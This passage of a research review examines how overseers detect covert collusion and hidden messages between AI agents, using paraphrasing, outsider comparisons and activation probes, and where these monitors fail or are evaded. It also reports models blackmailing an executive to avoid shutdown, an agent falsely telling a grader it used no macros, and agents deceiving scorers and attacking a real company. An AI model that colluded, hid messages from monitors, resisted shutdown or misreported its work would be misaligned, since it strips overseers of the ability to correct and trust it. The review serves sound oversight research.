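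The classical way to detect steganography is to compare a message with a large sample of normal ones. This takes few resources and can catch crude steganography. But Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that the method is circular for language models, because the overseer must already know which text is innocent in order to collect the sample. Normal writing also differs between models and changes with training, so a sample from one model may be a poor standard for another.

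An overseer can ask a judge model whether a message looks suspicious without giving it a reference sample. This works if the hidden content looks odd or the judge knows what to look for. In Dineen and colleagues' experiment, the judge was at a disadvantage because it saw only the public report and one summary at a time. A judge shown every earlier round, including the secrets and outcomes, could learn the sender's habits as the receiver did, but Dineen and colleagues didn't test such a judge on the incident summaries.

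Knowing roughly what to look for isn't always enough either. Rose and colleagues report that a Claude Sonnet judge with examples of collusion caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs in a card-counting game where agents signalled through their public behaviour.

### Rewording the messages

A warden can also change the letters before delivering them. Anderson recounts that a wartime postal censor in the United States changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?", evidently because the exact word mattered more than it would in an ordinary message.

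The same test works on AI agents. Another model rewrites each message while keeping its open meaning, and the overseer checks whether the agents' joint performance falls. When Dineen and colleagues did this to the final summaries in the Sol games, the receiver's accuracy dropped from 98.8% to 45%. Since guessing gives 25%, a little over a quarter of its advantage survived:

(45 − 25) / (98.8 − 25) ≈ 0.27

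A fall in performance after rewriting doesn't prove there was a hidden message, because rewriting can also change facts or drop a detail that the receiver legitimately needs. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that rewording a model's reasoning can moderately reduce its performance if the model hasn't been trained to handle this. Dineen and colleagues therefore looked separately at 28 summaries that were faithful to the report both before and after rewriting. The receiver was right on all 28 before rewriting and on 12 afterward, so changed facts can't explain the whole drop.

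It is even harder to conclude anything from stable performance after rewording, because rewording removes a signal in the choice of words but not one in the choice of what to say. If agent A can report on its invoices in any order, the order could carry a signal, and a good paraphrase would preserve it. Motwani and colleagues prove that an agent's freedom to choose between meanings sets the limit on how much information can pass through an ideal paraphraser. An overseer could also change the order, but may not know whether it matters for the work.

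Agents can also adapt to rewording. In three further games, Dineen and colleagues reworded every summary from the first round onward. The agents learned more slowly but ended at 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, while the matching games without rewording all reached 100%. Rewording therefore works better as a surprise test of an established channel than as a permanent defence. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) raises the same problem for training, where a model might learn codes that survive a particular paraphraser. It suggests training with one paraphraser, then switching to a very different one.

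Anthropic uses a more elaborate version to check whether a model's written reasoning contains a code. According to Anwar and colleagues, the company trains one copy of the original model on the reasoning and another on a paraphrase of it. If the first copy performs better, that suggests the exact wording carried information, though the paraphrase may just have been worse training data. Equal performance doesn't rule out a code, because the first copy may have failed to learn it even if the model that wrote the reasoning could use it.

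### Comparing a partner with an outsider

Anwar and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on how the text looks. If a message hides information that only its intended receiver can decode, the message should help that receiver more than it helps an equally capable outsider. For each reader, the overseer measures

gain = success rate with the message − success rate without it.

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains. Dividing it by the partner's gain gives the fraction of the message's value to the partner that the outsider can't get.

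Suppose agent A knows which of four suppliers the operator will audit next and must not tell agent B. The overseer suspects that A's invoice reports reveal the name anyway. It replays the reports to B and to C, a fresh copy of the same model that has never worked with A, and asks each to guess the supplier.

| | Correct without A's report | Correct with A's report | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the partner | 25% | 85% | 60 points |
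| C, the outsider | 25% | 40% | 15 points |

B gains 60 points and C gains 15. C's gain comes from clues that anyone could use; perhaps A mentions one supplier more often. The other 45 points, three quarters of B's gain, depend on information about A's messages that B has and C doesn't.

The same calculation works for Dineen and colleagues' experiment, because a receiver without its memory is an outsider. If receivers with and without the memory would both guess right 25% of the time without a message, the message raises accuracy by 73.8 percentage points with the memory and 1.2 without it. The normalised gap is then 1 − 1.2/73.8 ≈ 0.98.

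Anwar and colleagues trained small models to track whether a coin showed heads or tails while writing notes in private code words. A model's own notes raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same notes raised the accuracy of a model that knew half the code words by 37 points. The normalised gap, which is the difference between the two gains divided by the first, was therefore 0.29. It was 0.92 for a model that had learned none of the code words.

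#### Choosing the outsider

If the outsider is less capable than the partner, it may miss information that is stated openly, and the resulting gap will look like evidence of a code. The gap also depends on how well each does the task without help. In one test, a weaker outsider gained more than the partner from fully readable text because it had started out worse at the task, so the gap was negative. Giving the outsider more time to think can shrink a gap, since it may work out the code.

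An outsider that is too similar to the partner causes the opposite error. Dineen and colleagues asked separate copies of Sol to match four descriptions of the weather with four values. The copies favoured the same order before they had interacted, and a fresh receiver could read every value from a sender that followed this order. A fresh copy used as the outsider would gain as much as the partner, so the gap would be zero even though the sender had passed the partner a secret. Using several outsiders, including capable ones from other model families, reduces the risk of both errors.

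#### What the gap can miss

The test needs messages that the overseer can intercept and replay, a safe way to observe the reader's response, and the right question. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in some written reasoning but left the numbers readable. An outsider could still use the text to solve the mathematics problems, so the gap was near zero. The gap was large when the question was whether the author had mentioned being tested.

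Timing is another weakness, since the partner may not act on the information until long after the test, or may not yet be able to read it. In the version of Dineen and colleagues' game with prepared sentences, a key worked out from the final messages was better at decoding round-four messages than the receiver had been at the time. A partner that suspects a test could also answer badly on purpose, but it would have to guess how well the outsider will do to close the gap exactly.

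A message can be harmful even when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In the training data, applicants' nationality determined the decisions, and the researchers penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe one group of applicants in a more negative tone. Both the model and an outsider could predict the decision from the summary about 88% of the time, so the summary hid nothing from a capable reader. But it still passed on a bias it should not have contained. An overseer should look at the outsider's gain as well as the gap.

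A large gap also doesn't prove that the agents meant to hide anything. Agents with a shared history may understand abbreviations that a newcomer doesn't, just as colleagues do. A large gap is much more incriminating if the question is about information the sender was told to keep confidential, as in the audit example.

### Tests on activations

A probe may detect collusion even when the text looks normal, but only if the signs in new situations resemble those in its labelled training examples. Rose and colleagues' best methods almost perfectly separated colluding from innocent runs of the card game. But Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that such probes mostly detect that someone told an agent to collude. Such a probe would be of little use against a channel like Sol's, where the instruction was to keep the secret.

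### Strange text that hides nothing

Unusual wording can be a sign of a hidden message, but training can also produce it for other reasons, as it did in Facebook's bots. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage of oddly worded reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model and can't say whether the wording is a code or a harmless by-product of training.

Even text that improves a model's performance may carry no information. In an experiment in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model wrote out its reasoning about one question and then had to answer a second. The researchers penalised it in training if the reasoning contained anything relevant to the second question. It learned to write empty text and still answered the second question correctly 96.5% of the time. Deleting the text lowered this to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token (a word or piece of a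 word) restored the accuracy completely. This suggests that the improvement came from having any text there at all, rather than from a code hidden in it.

Sullivan and Koller used a similar control on the models they had trained on school mathematics. They replaced each piece of reasoning with pieces of similar length that the same model had written for other questions. On average, this made every model less likely to give its original answer, so the content of the reasoning did affect their answers. An overseer can try the same swap on unreadable messages between agents. If the receiver does equally well after the swap, the messages probably hide nothing that affects the task.

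## Can probes of a model's activations tell who is colluding?

A probe can pick out agents told to collude, even when their messages look innocent. It is much worse at identifying which of those agents followed the instruction, and it has so far done badly at detecting collusion that nobody requested.

### From activations to a list of suspects

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. In Qwen3-32B, each list has 5,120 numbers. To train a probe, researchers run many conversations in which they know who is colluding. They save one list per message, usually from the last token and a layer near the middle, and rescale each number to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then fit a logistic regression, which looks for weights w and a constant b that make

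P(colluder) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · z + b))

high for colluders and low for honest agents. Here z is the rescaled list, and w · z means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The probe is linear because it uses only this weighted sum.

Dividing w by its length gives a direction d, and an agent's score is z · d. Suppose a model had only two activations and training produced d = (0.6, 0.8). An agent with activations (2, 2.25) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2.25 = 3.0, and an agent with activations (−1, 1) scores 0.2.

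An overseer still has to combine each agent's score into a judgment about the group. Suppose agents A, B, C and D score 3.0, 2.8, 0.2 and 0. The simplest rule, which Rose and colleagues call Peak Suspicion, takes the highest score, 3.0, and flags the group if it exceeds a threshold. Their Deception Split assumes that exactly two agents collude and subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which gives 2.9 − 0.1 = 2.8.

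If the number of colluders is unknown, a scan can try every possible set of suspects. For k suspects among n agents, Mohsin and Rahman calculate

(average score of the suspects − average score of the others) / √(1/k + 1/(n − k)).

For A and B this is 2.8. For A alone it is (3.0 − 1.0)/√(1 + 1/3) ≈ 1.73, and for A, B and C together it is also 1.73, so the scan selects A and B. If the scores measure something other than collusion, the scan will select the wrong agents by just as wide a margin.

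### Near-perfect scores on NARCBench

Rose and colleagues built the benchmark NARCBench to test whether a probe trained on one kind of collusion detects others. The training examples are committee meetings in which four agents vote on a question, such as which of two patients should get a liver transplant. In the collusion runs of this scenario, two agents have instructions to favour the less suitable patient because the hospital's largest donor wants it. The colluders plan in a private channel, discuss the question with the whole committee for three rounds, and then vote. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios and ran each with and without colluders. They discarded 14 collusion runs because either the colluders didn't both vote for their assigned option or they showed no sign of coordinating.

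Two other settings were used only for testing. One contains six kinds of work, including reviewing software and covering a news story. In the other, two of four blackjack players are a card-counting team. The counter tracks whether the remaining cards favour the players and signals this through code hidden in casual conversation, and the partner bets accordingly. Each pair invents its own code. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant the partner should sit out, a question about the game meant a small bet, and enthusiasm about the table's luck meant a large one.

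The researchers tested four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and five rules for scoring the group. The table gives the AUROC of the worst and best rules for each model.

| Model | Card counting | Other kinds of work |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.76 to 1.00 | 0.58 to 0.86 |
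| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.40 to 0.99 | 0.56 to 0.72 |

On card counting, the best rule scored 0.99 or 1.00 for every model, but an overseer would have to choose a rule before knowing which one works. For GPT-OSS, the best rule measures how similar the agents' activations are and scored 0.99, while Deception Split scored 0.40, worse than guessing. An overseer who chose by results from the committee meetings would have passed over the similarity rule, because it scored 0.91 there and the other four scored 1.00.

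The AUROC also makes the alarm look more useful than it would be. On the other kinds of work, the best rule for Llama caught only 38% of the colluding runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On card counting, one rule caught every colluding run without a false alarm, but there were only 20 innocent games. A detector that flags 10% of innocent games would have about a 12% chance of raising no false alarms in 20 of them.

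Judge models that read the table talk needed to know what to look for. A Qwen3-32B judge caught one of the 20 colluding games, and three after the researchers told it about card counting. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40 games, innocent ones included, when it had no hint. When told about card counting, it caught 19 colluding games but wrongly flagged nine innocent ones. It made no mistakes when it also had examples of coded table talk. With examples from the committee meetings, which are roughly what the probes had trained on, it caught 11 of the 20 colluding games, as mentioned earlier, and raised no false alarms.

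The bets show how well the codes worked. The correlation between the partner's bets and the card count averaged 0.42 over the colluding games and was close to zero for all other players. In one game it was −0.88, so the partner bet most when the odds were worst. Rose and colleagues kept such games because the pair was still attempting the scheme. The probes still separated colluding from innocent games almost perfectly, so they can't have been detecting successful coordination.

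The probes may have been detecting the instruction to collude. Every colluder's prompt contained this instruction when the researchers recorded the activations, and no honest agent's prompt did. As precautions, the researchers gave all four agents the same final request and confirmed that a probe trained to separate two random halves of the honest agents did no better than chance. But neither half had received the instruction, so this check can't show whether the collusion probes depend on it.

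### A detector that looks for unusual agents

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, describe a detector called AcMAS that needs no examples of bad behaviour to learn a direction. They average the activations of agents doing normal work and measure how far an agent's activations depart from this average:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity.

Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The researchers flag an agent whose distance exceeds 0.12, a threshold they chose using known attacks. They tested AcMAS on agents attacked through disguised instructions, false tool results or poisoned memories. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.92 to 0.95, and it flagged 4% to 7% of unaffected agents.

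AcMAS can also move a flagged agent's activations back towards the normal average and have it answer again, instead of removing it from the team. This reduced the success rate of attacks from 85% or more to 5% or less. But the tests share NARCBench's weakness. The attacked agents had received hostile material and the others hadn't, so a detector could score well by picking up the material, whether or not the agent acted on it.

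### Agents that received the instruction and refused

Mohsin and Rahman tested this possibility by adding agents that are told to collude but refuse. They reused the NARCBench committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, and added a second task in which a review board decides whether to accept a flawed software change. Copies of the small model Qwen3-14B played most of the agents.

At some point in the discussion, the colluders receive a private brief telling them to steer the group towards a target option without being noticed. If there are at least two, they can also write to each other privately. The refusers get the same brief and invitation to talk privately, plus a note that they have decided not to go along with the brief. Other innocent groups resemble colluders because their agents either use a private channel for honest work or openly say they prefer the target.

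In one collusion run, a committee has to decide whether to fix security holes in a state's voting software before an election or accept the vendor's assurance that nothing is wrong. Two members, Ursula and Amara, have been told to collude. Amara privately suggests presenting the vendor's option as "both technically and operationally prudent", and Ursula then repeats those words in the public discussion. Someone who reads only Ursula's public message would take it for an independent opinion.

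A probe trained with the NARCBench recipe could not tell colluders from refusers. Its AUROC was 0.46, about the same as guessing. The researchers also rebuilt AcMAS, whose code is not public. Their version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, along with 76% of the agents that used a private channel honestly and 19% of ordinary honest agents. An alarm is therefore weak evidence that an agent obeyed a planted instruction. The detector could still be useful against attacks, since an overseer may want to know which agents have read such an instruction even if they ignored it.

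#### A better probe with the same problem

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe, whose honest training examples included refusers and the other innocent lookalikes. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 86% of collusion attempts in the committee task before the vote. It also separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00.

However, the refusers' prompts contained the extra note, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting prompts with a brief but no note. To check, the researchers removed the brief, the note and the private messages from the prompts and rescored the same public messages. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in other tests, to 0.75 for code review, 0.77 for Qwen3-32B and 0.80 for Mistral-Small-24B. Some of the drop may have come from testing the probe on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

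Another comparison, which leaves the prompts intact, supports the same explanation. The probe flagged 90% of the collusion runs in which colluders acted on the brief, and 59% of those in which they received it but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. It flagged 5% of the runs with refusers. When the researchers used the probe as a live alarm, it usually went off in the same round the brief arrived.

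The scan described above identified exactly the right agents before the vote, without being given their number. On this benchmark, however, that result mostly shows which agents have the brief rather than which are colluding.

Probes that look for prompt injections have a similar problem. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found that an agent's position in the conversation and the length of the texts, without any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. In the applications they had been trained on, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of injection-free conversations at the same point in the same task. Adding these harmless conversations and other lookalikes to the training data cut this to 17%.

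Mohsin and Rahman ran a comparable check on their own data, using a classifier based on message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size. It separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC was only 0.54 when the comparison was with refusers. A probe's high score at separating colluders from ordinary honest agents is therefore weak evidence that it detects anything about collusion.

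### When the votes give the answer away

A detector can also score well because it runs too late. Mohsin and Rahman count an attempt as successful if every colluder votes for the target. A simple rule that flags any group in which someone voted for the target can therefore identify successful collusion after the vote with an AUROC of 0.990, without using a model. The same rule finds nothing before the vote. When failed attempts were also counted, judge models that read the discussion scored 0.97 after the vote but 0.67 before it.

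They say that NARCBench scores its committee meetings after the vote. One passage in the current version of NARCBench describes using activations from the three rounds of discussion, but another describes measuring them at the final vote. Either way, votes can't explain the card-counting results, because nobody votes in card counting.

### How much does the public discussion reveal?

Probes usually beat judge models and text classifiers in these tests, possibly because the public text contains little evidence. Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message argued for. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The researchers built a classifier that used every agent's public position in every round. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 5% of all attempts and none of those in which no colluder had publicly argued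 for the target.

Most collusion attempts without public advocacy failed. They make up only 19% of the successful attempts, so an overseer can learn more from the public text about collusion that succeeds than about collusion that fails. The overseer would still want to know about failed attempts, because the same agents might succeed with a less careful committee.

Mohsin and Rahman's own results contradict their assumption that no reader of the public record could find more than their classifier did. Two ordinary text classifiers caught 18% and 20% of the attempts at the same false-alarm rate, and a Mistral judge caught 25%, presumably by using tone or wording that the labels leave out. Their classifier's 5% is a limit on what the agents' stated positions reveal, and the limit for the text as a whole must be at least 25%. Mohsin and Rahman are right, though, that the stronger probe's 86%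 is not a fair comparison, because much of its lead came from a brief that the text readers never saw.

### What remains without the instruction

An agent's decision to collude may still be detectable in its activations. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the brief and told them they were free to choose whether to go along with it. Some joined and others refused, but all had the same prompt, so a probe trained to separate the two groups can't succeed by detecting the instruction.

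This decision probe separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98 on scenarios that were not in its training data. It also separated the original colluders from the original refusers with an AUROC of 0.93. After the researchers removed the brief, its AUROC on that second test fell to 0.73, while the stronger probe's fell to 0.61. So some of the signal comes from the decision, or from what the agents wrote because of it.

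The decision probe is a weak alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its best version caught 45% of collusion attempts. The agents it most often flagged by mistake were coordinating honestly in private, so it seems to detect agreement with a partner more than secret intent. More examples of the same kind are unlikely to help much. When the researchers increased the number of joiners in the training data from 160 to 674, a basic version's recall rose only from 10% to 14%.

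Some evidence from single models suggests that probes work better when trained on behavior the model chose than on behavior it was instructed to produce. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B. A probe trained on lies the model told without instruction detected instructed lies with an AUROC of 0.999. A probe trained on instructed lies reached 0.918 on the uninstructed ones. The experiment covers one model, and the uninstructed lies were probably harder to detect in any case, since even a probe trained on them reached only 0.981.

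#### A goal trained into the weights

Agents can also acquire a collusive goal through training, in which case no prompt mentions it. Mohsin and Rahman made two modified versions of Qwen3-14B. They trained one on the replies of colluders, with the brief removed, and the other on the replies of agents that had coordinated honestly. In a pilot test, agents with the collusive version voted for the target 96% of the time under an ordinary honest prompt, while agents with the honest version never did.

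The stronger probe, which was trained only on prompted agents, separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995. It reached 0.991 on public messages written before any of these agents had publicly argued for the target. So the probe detects more than the presence of a brief. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that it detects an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. That would fit the runs in which colluders had the brief but did not act on it. But the collusive version learned from colluders' replies, so the probe may be responding to traces of their style.

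The thresholds didn't transfer from the original benchmark. At the threshold that gave 1% false alarms there, the stronger probe flagged every run with the collusive version, but also 21% of runs with the honest version and 28% of runs with the unmodified model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs.

#### Erasing the direction

A probe can be accurate even if the model makes no use of what the probe detects. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers removed the probe's direction d from the colluders' activations while they were writing. For an agent with activations z, this means subtracting the part that lies along d:

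new z = z − (z · d) d.

In the earlier two-number example, the agent at (2, 2.25) has a score of 3.0. Subtracting 3.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) moves it to (0.2, −0.15), where its score is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.

Erasing the direction reduced the colluders' success rate from 41% of runs to 26%, whereas the rate was 43% when a random direction was erased. This is evidence that the model uses the direction when it colludes. The direction isn't sufficient for collusion, because adding it to refusers did not make them collude, even when the researchers added so much that the text became garbled. Erasing it isn't a reliable safeguard either, since about a quarter of attempts still succeeded.

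### Collusion that nobody requested

Rose and colleagues also tried their probes on agents that hadn't been told to collude. They used a task from another research group, in which two agents check each other's work for ten rounds. A faulty character counter prevents the agents from sending enough material for a proper check, but agents still approved the work in 229 of 480 rounds. Of the five group rules, the best reached an AUROC of 0.73, another reached 0.64, and the other three were at chance. Some of the agents that approved the work may have judged badly rather than colluded, and a Claude judge found explicit talk of colluding in only two of the rounds.

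Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to conversations released by the task's designers, where it performed at chance (AUROC 0.50). A classifier that only counts words reached 0.89, because the agents discussed their collusion openly in the channel. In such cases, an overseer would have done far better by reading the messages than by using the probe. The two studies agree that a probe trained on agents instructed to collude transfers poorly, but they differ on how openly agents collude in this task, probably because they used different runs and looked at different parts of them.

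Rose and colleagues tried to imitate the OpenAI incident of July 2026, but their agents colluded too rarely to settle whether probes can detect it. They gave groups of four GPT-OSS-120B agents a shared message board with a note asking for help. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but the probes came from a different model, and the researchers had to shorten that model's longer vectors to fit GPT-OSS-120B's.

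### If one group in 1,000 colludes

The decision probe's recall of 45% may sound useful for a first attempt, but most of its alarms would be false. Suppose an overseer monitors 100,000 groups and 100 of them collude. The probe catches 45 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 innocent groups, which is 999. The share of alarms that are correct is

45 / (45 + 999) ≈ 4.3%.

A stricter threshold helps somewhat. Mohsin and Rahman report a recall of 24% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that threshold, the probe would catch 24 colluding groups and flag about 100 innocent ones. About 19% of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss three quarters of the colluding groups.

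Both calculations assume the false-alarm rate stays where the overseer set it. When the researchers moved the stronger probe between the committee and code-review tasks without changing its threshold, false alarms rose from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. If the decision probe's false-alarm rate rose to 4%, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. Resetting the threshold requires innocent conversations from the new task, but no examples of collusion.

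Stricter thresholds can greatly reduce recall. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for false statements by tool-using agents. Despite an AUROC of 0.979, the probe caught 57% of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 19% at 1%.

A probe with many false alarms can still be worth running if its alarms only trigger a closer look. Kale and Vishwanath describe using prompt-injection probes as a fast first filter before a slower second check. In the example, the decision probe flags 1,044 of the 100,000 groups. Suppose a second check confirms 80% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. It would confirm 36 colluding groups and 20 innocent ones, so 64% of the confirmed cases would be real. The second check could be a rerun with altered messages, which would take too much computation for every group but not for 1,044. The 55 colluding groups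 that the probe missed would remain undetected.

Rose and colleagues propose another remedy, accumulating evidence over several interactions. After each one, the overseer calculates how many times more likely the score would be if the group were colluding than if it were innocent, then multiplies together the ratios from all the interactions so far. Three interactions with a ratio of 5 each give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. If the group is innocent and the overseer knows how innocent groups score, the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The researchers have not yet tested this method. It would not help with a probe that responds to the instruction, because the product would rise each time an agent refused the same instruction.

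### Checks for a collusion monitor

Mohsin and Rahman turn their experiments into a checklist, which applies to monitors that read text as well as to probes:

| Check | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Score every attempt, successful or not, before the outcome | The monitor uses the votes |
| Include agents that received the instruction and refused | It detects who received the instruction |
| Remove the instruction and score the same messages again | It depends on the brief or the refusal note |
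| Compare agents that chose differently under the same prompt | It responds to the prompt and not to the choice |
| Try a classifier that has only features such as message length and speaking order | The task is solvable without the model |
| Measure how much the public record reveals | A probe's lead over text monitors looks like better detection |
| Test a goal trained into the weights | The monitor works only on instructions |
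| Report recall at 1% and 0.1% false alarms, with enough innocent cases | A high AUROC hides a useless alarm |
| Set the threshold on new wordings and tasks | The promised false-alarm rate doesn't hold |

Most of these checks need only additional test runs, so there is little reason to skip them. Comparing agents that joined with agents that didn't, under the same prompt, is probably the most valuable check because it comes closest to isolating the decision. It still doesn't isolate it fully, because the agents' choices weren't assigned at random and those that joined also wrote different things.

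The checklist rests on fairly narrow experiments. One person wrote all the scenarios, and both tasks have the same structure. The models had between 14 and 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the strongest models have. According to an automatic check, the colluders had not acted on the brief in 15% of the collusion runs, but no person reviewed those cases.

The colluders also didn't try very hard to escape detection. When the researchers warned all the agents that a monitor was examining their activations, the stronger probe's recall fell from 87% to 71% under one of the group rules. It fell to 55% when the researchers also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Most of the loss came from a general shift in the probe's scores, and resetting the threshold recovered much of it. Agents trained to evade a probe could be much harder to catch, but neither study tested such agents.

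Probes also require access to the activations of every agent. The company that runs a closed model has this access, but a firm that rents the model over the internet doesn't. OpenAI could have run a probe on its agents in July 2026. But nobody had instructed those agents to collude, and the probes tested so far have performed worst on uninstructed collusion.

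## Can an observer tell whether an agent treats the situation as fiction?

An agent may write conspiratorial messages because it believes it is in a story, a game or a test. Researchers can sometimes detect this belief in a single model, even when the model doesn't mention it. But an agent with this belief can still do harm. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents attacked a real company even though they knew they were taking a test.

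### The role-play account

According to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), a language model produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next, given the text so far and the human writing it learned from. A chatbot's hidden instructions describe a character, usually a helpful assistant, so the most likely continuation is what that character would write. The character can change during the conversation. If the conversation begins to resemble a story about an AI under threat, the model can draw on novels and films in which the AI fights back.

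The same could happen between agents. Suppose A and B are checking invoices, and A writes that nobody would notice if they approved a fake one. The exchange now reads like a crime story, and an accomplice's reply would be a plausible next line, so B may agree without this affecting what it later does with the invoice. Moltbook's theatrical posts fit this account. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traced what agents wrote there mainly to their personality files, their instructions and whatever text they had just read.

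Shanahan and colleagues' best argument concerns the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot only has to give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, sees the object and has the chatbot generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well, so it can't have chosen one at the start.

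An observer can use the same test on an apparent conspiracy. After A and B have agreed on "the plan", the observer restarts A from that point 50 times and asks which invoice the plan is about. If the answers name many different invoices, A had not settled on one when it agreed. Identical answers are harder to interpret, because one invoice may be the obvious choice. Shanahan and colleagues also point out that a chatbot could commit itself by recording its chosen object in hidden notes. Many agents now write private reasoning before they act, so the argument applies less well to them.

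Rerunning a conversation can also expose a deceptive role. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that plays a dishonest car dealer. To play the role well, it has to lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. An investigator can pose as each buyer and compare the answers, without deciding whether the chatbot has any beliefs.

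In the strongest version of this account, a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice behind the characters. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether A really meant to approve the fake invoice. But the paper is mainly about models that have only learned to predict text. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how far the account still applies after reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to train agents.

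### A played part can do real damage

Shanahan and colleagues themselves warn against taking comfort from the role-play account. If an agent can send email or use a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences, and a person it cheats out of money is no better off because it was playing a role. Alexander makes the same point about Moltbook with his example of the barbarian warlord. If B approves the fake invoice, the firm pays it whether or not B treated the situation as fiction.

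An overseer needs to know whether B's role-play extends from the chat to the payment tool, and whether B would act differently if it thought the situation was real. These questions have become practical. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and that investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

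It also matters whether the agent thinks it is in a story or a test. An agent playing a criminal in a story is supposed to go through with the crime, whereas one that suspects a safety test has a reason to refuse. An observer who learns only that the agent doesn't think the situation is real can't predict which it will do.

### Blackmail in a scene that seemed real

The best-known evidence that a model's beliefs about whether its situation is real affect its behaviour comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Researchers had models play an email agent at a fictional company. The agent learns from emails that an executive, Kyle, plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. The researchers made alternatives to blackmail look hopeless, for example by implying that the chief executive and the rest of the board could not be reached. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in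 86% of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96% when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction.

The models may have been completing a story, since the scene in Anthropic's prompts reads like a plot. Willison, who blogs about AI, quotes a passage in which Anthropic acknowledges that the prompts put many important facts close together. The passage refers to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun on stage in the first act must go off later. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports a test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the models' self-preservation depended on one line of the instructions.

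To examine this, Anthropic told Opus 4 in the prompt that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and that it should first consider which. In 500 runs, Opus 4 called the situation an evaluation in 64.8% and real in 21.4%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real and in 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

This counts against the idea that Opus 4 blackmailed people only because it was playing along with a test. But Opus 4 sorted the runs itself, and it may have been more likely to call the scene real when its reasoning was already heading towards blackmail. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not show what drove its behaviour. The notice also offered only two options, neither of which was that the scene was a story.

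The same figures contain a sturdier comparison. The percentages correspond to about 59 cases of blackmail among the 107 runs called real, and 21 among the 324 called an evaluation. Even if all 69 runs without a verdict ended in blackmail, the total would be

(59 + 21 + 69) / 500 ≈ 30%,

against at least 86% without the notice. The researchers, not the model, decided which runs had the notice, so this is good evidence that it changed behaviour. It may have worked by raising the suspicion of a test or simply by making Opus 4 think for longer. Anthropic suggests that the model normally assumes a scene is real unless someone raises the question. If that were the whole explanation, the runs it called real should have contained about as much blackmail as the runs without the notice, and they contained considerably less.

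An agent that suspects a test doesn't always behave better. In training, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros (small stored programs). It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Its activations suggested that it meant the line to mislead the grader. OpenAI's agents also tried to deceive their scorer.

### Finding suspicions that a model doesn't write down

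The simplest way to check whether a model believes the situation is fictional is to read its reasoning, but this is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

An observer could instead ask the model afterwards whether the scene was a test, but the model might then notice clues it had missed at the time, or answer dishonestly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives these as reasons to look at the activations from when the model was writing.

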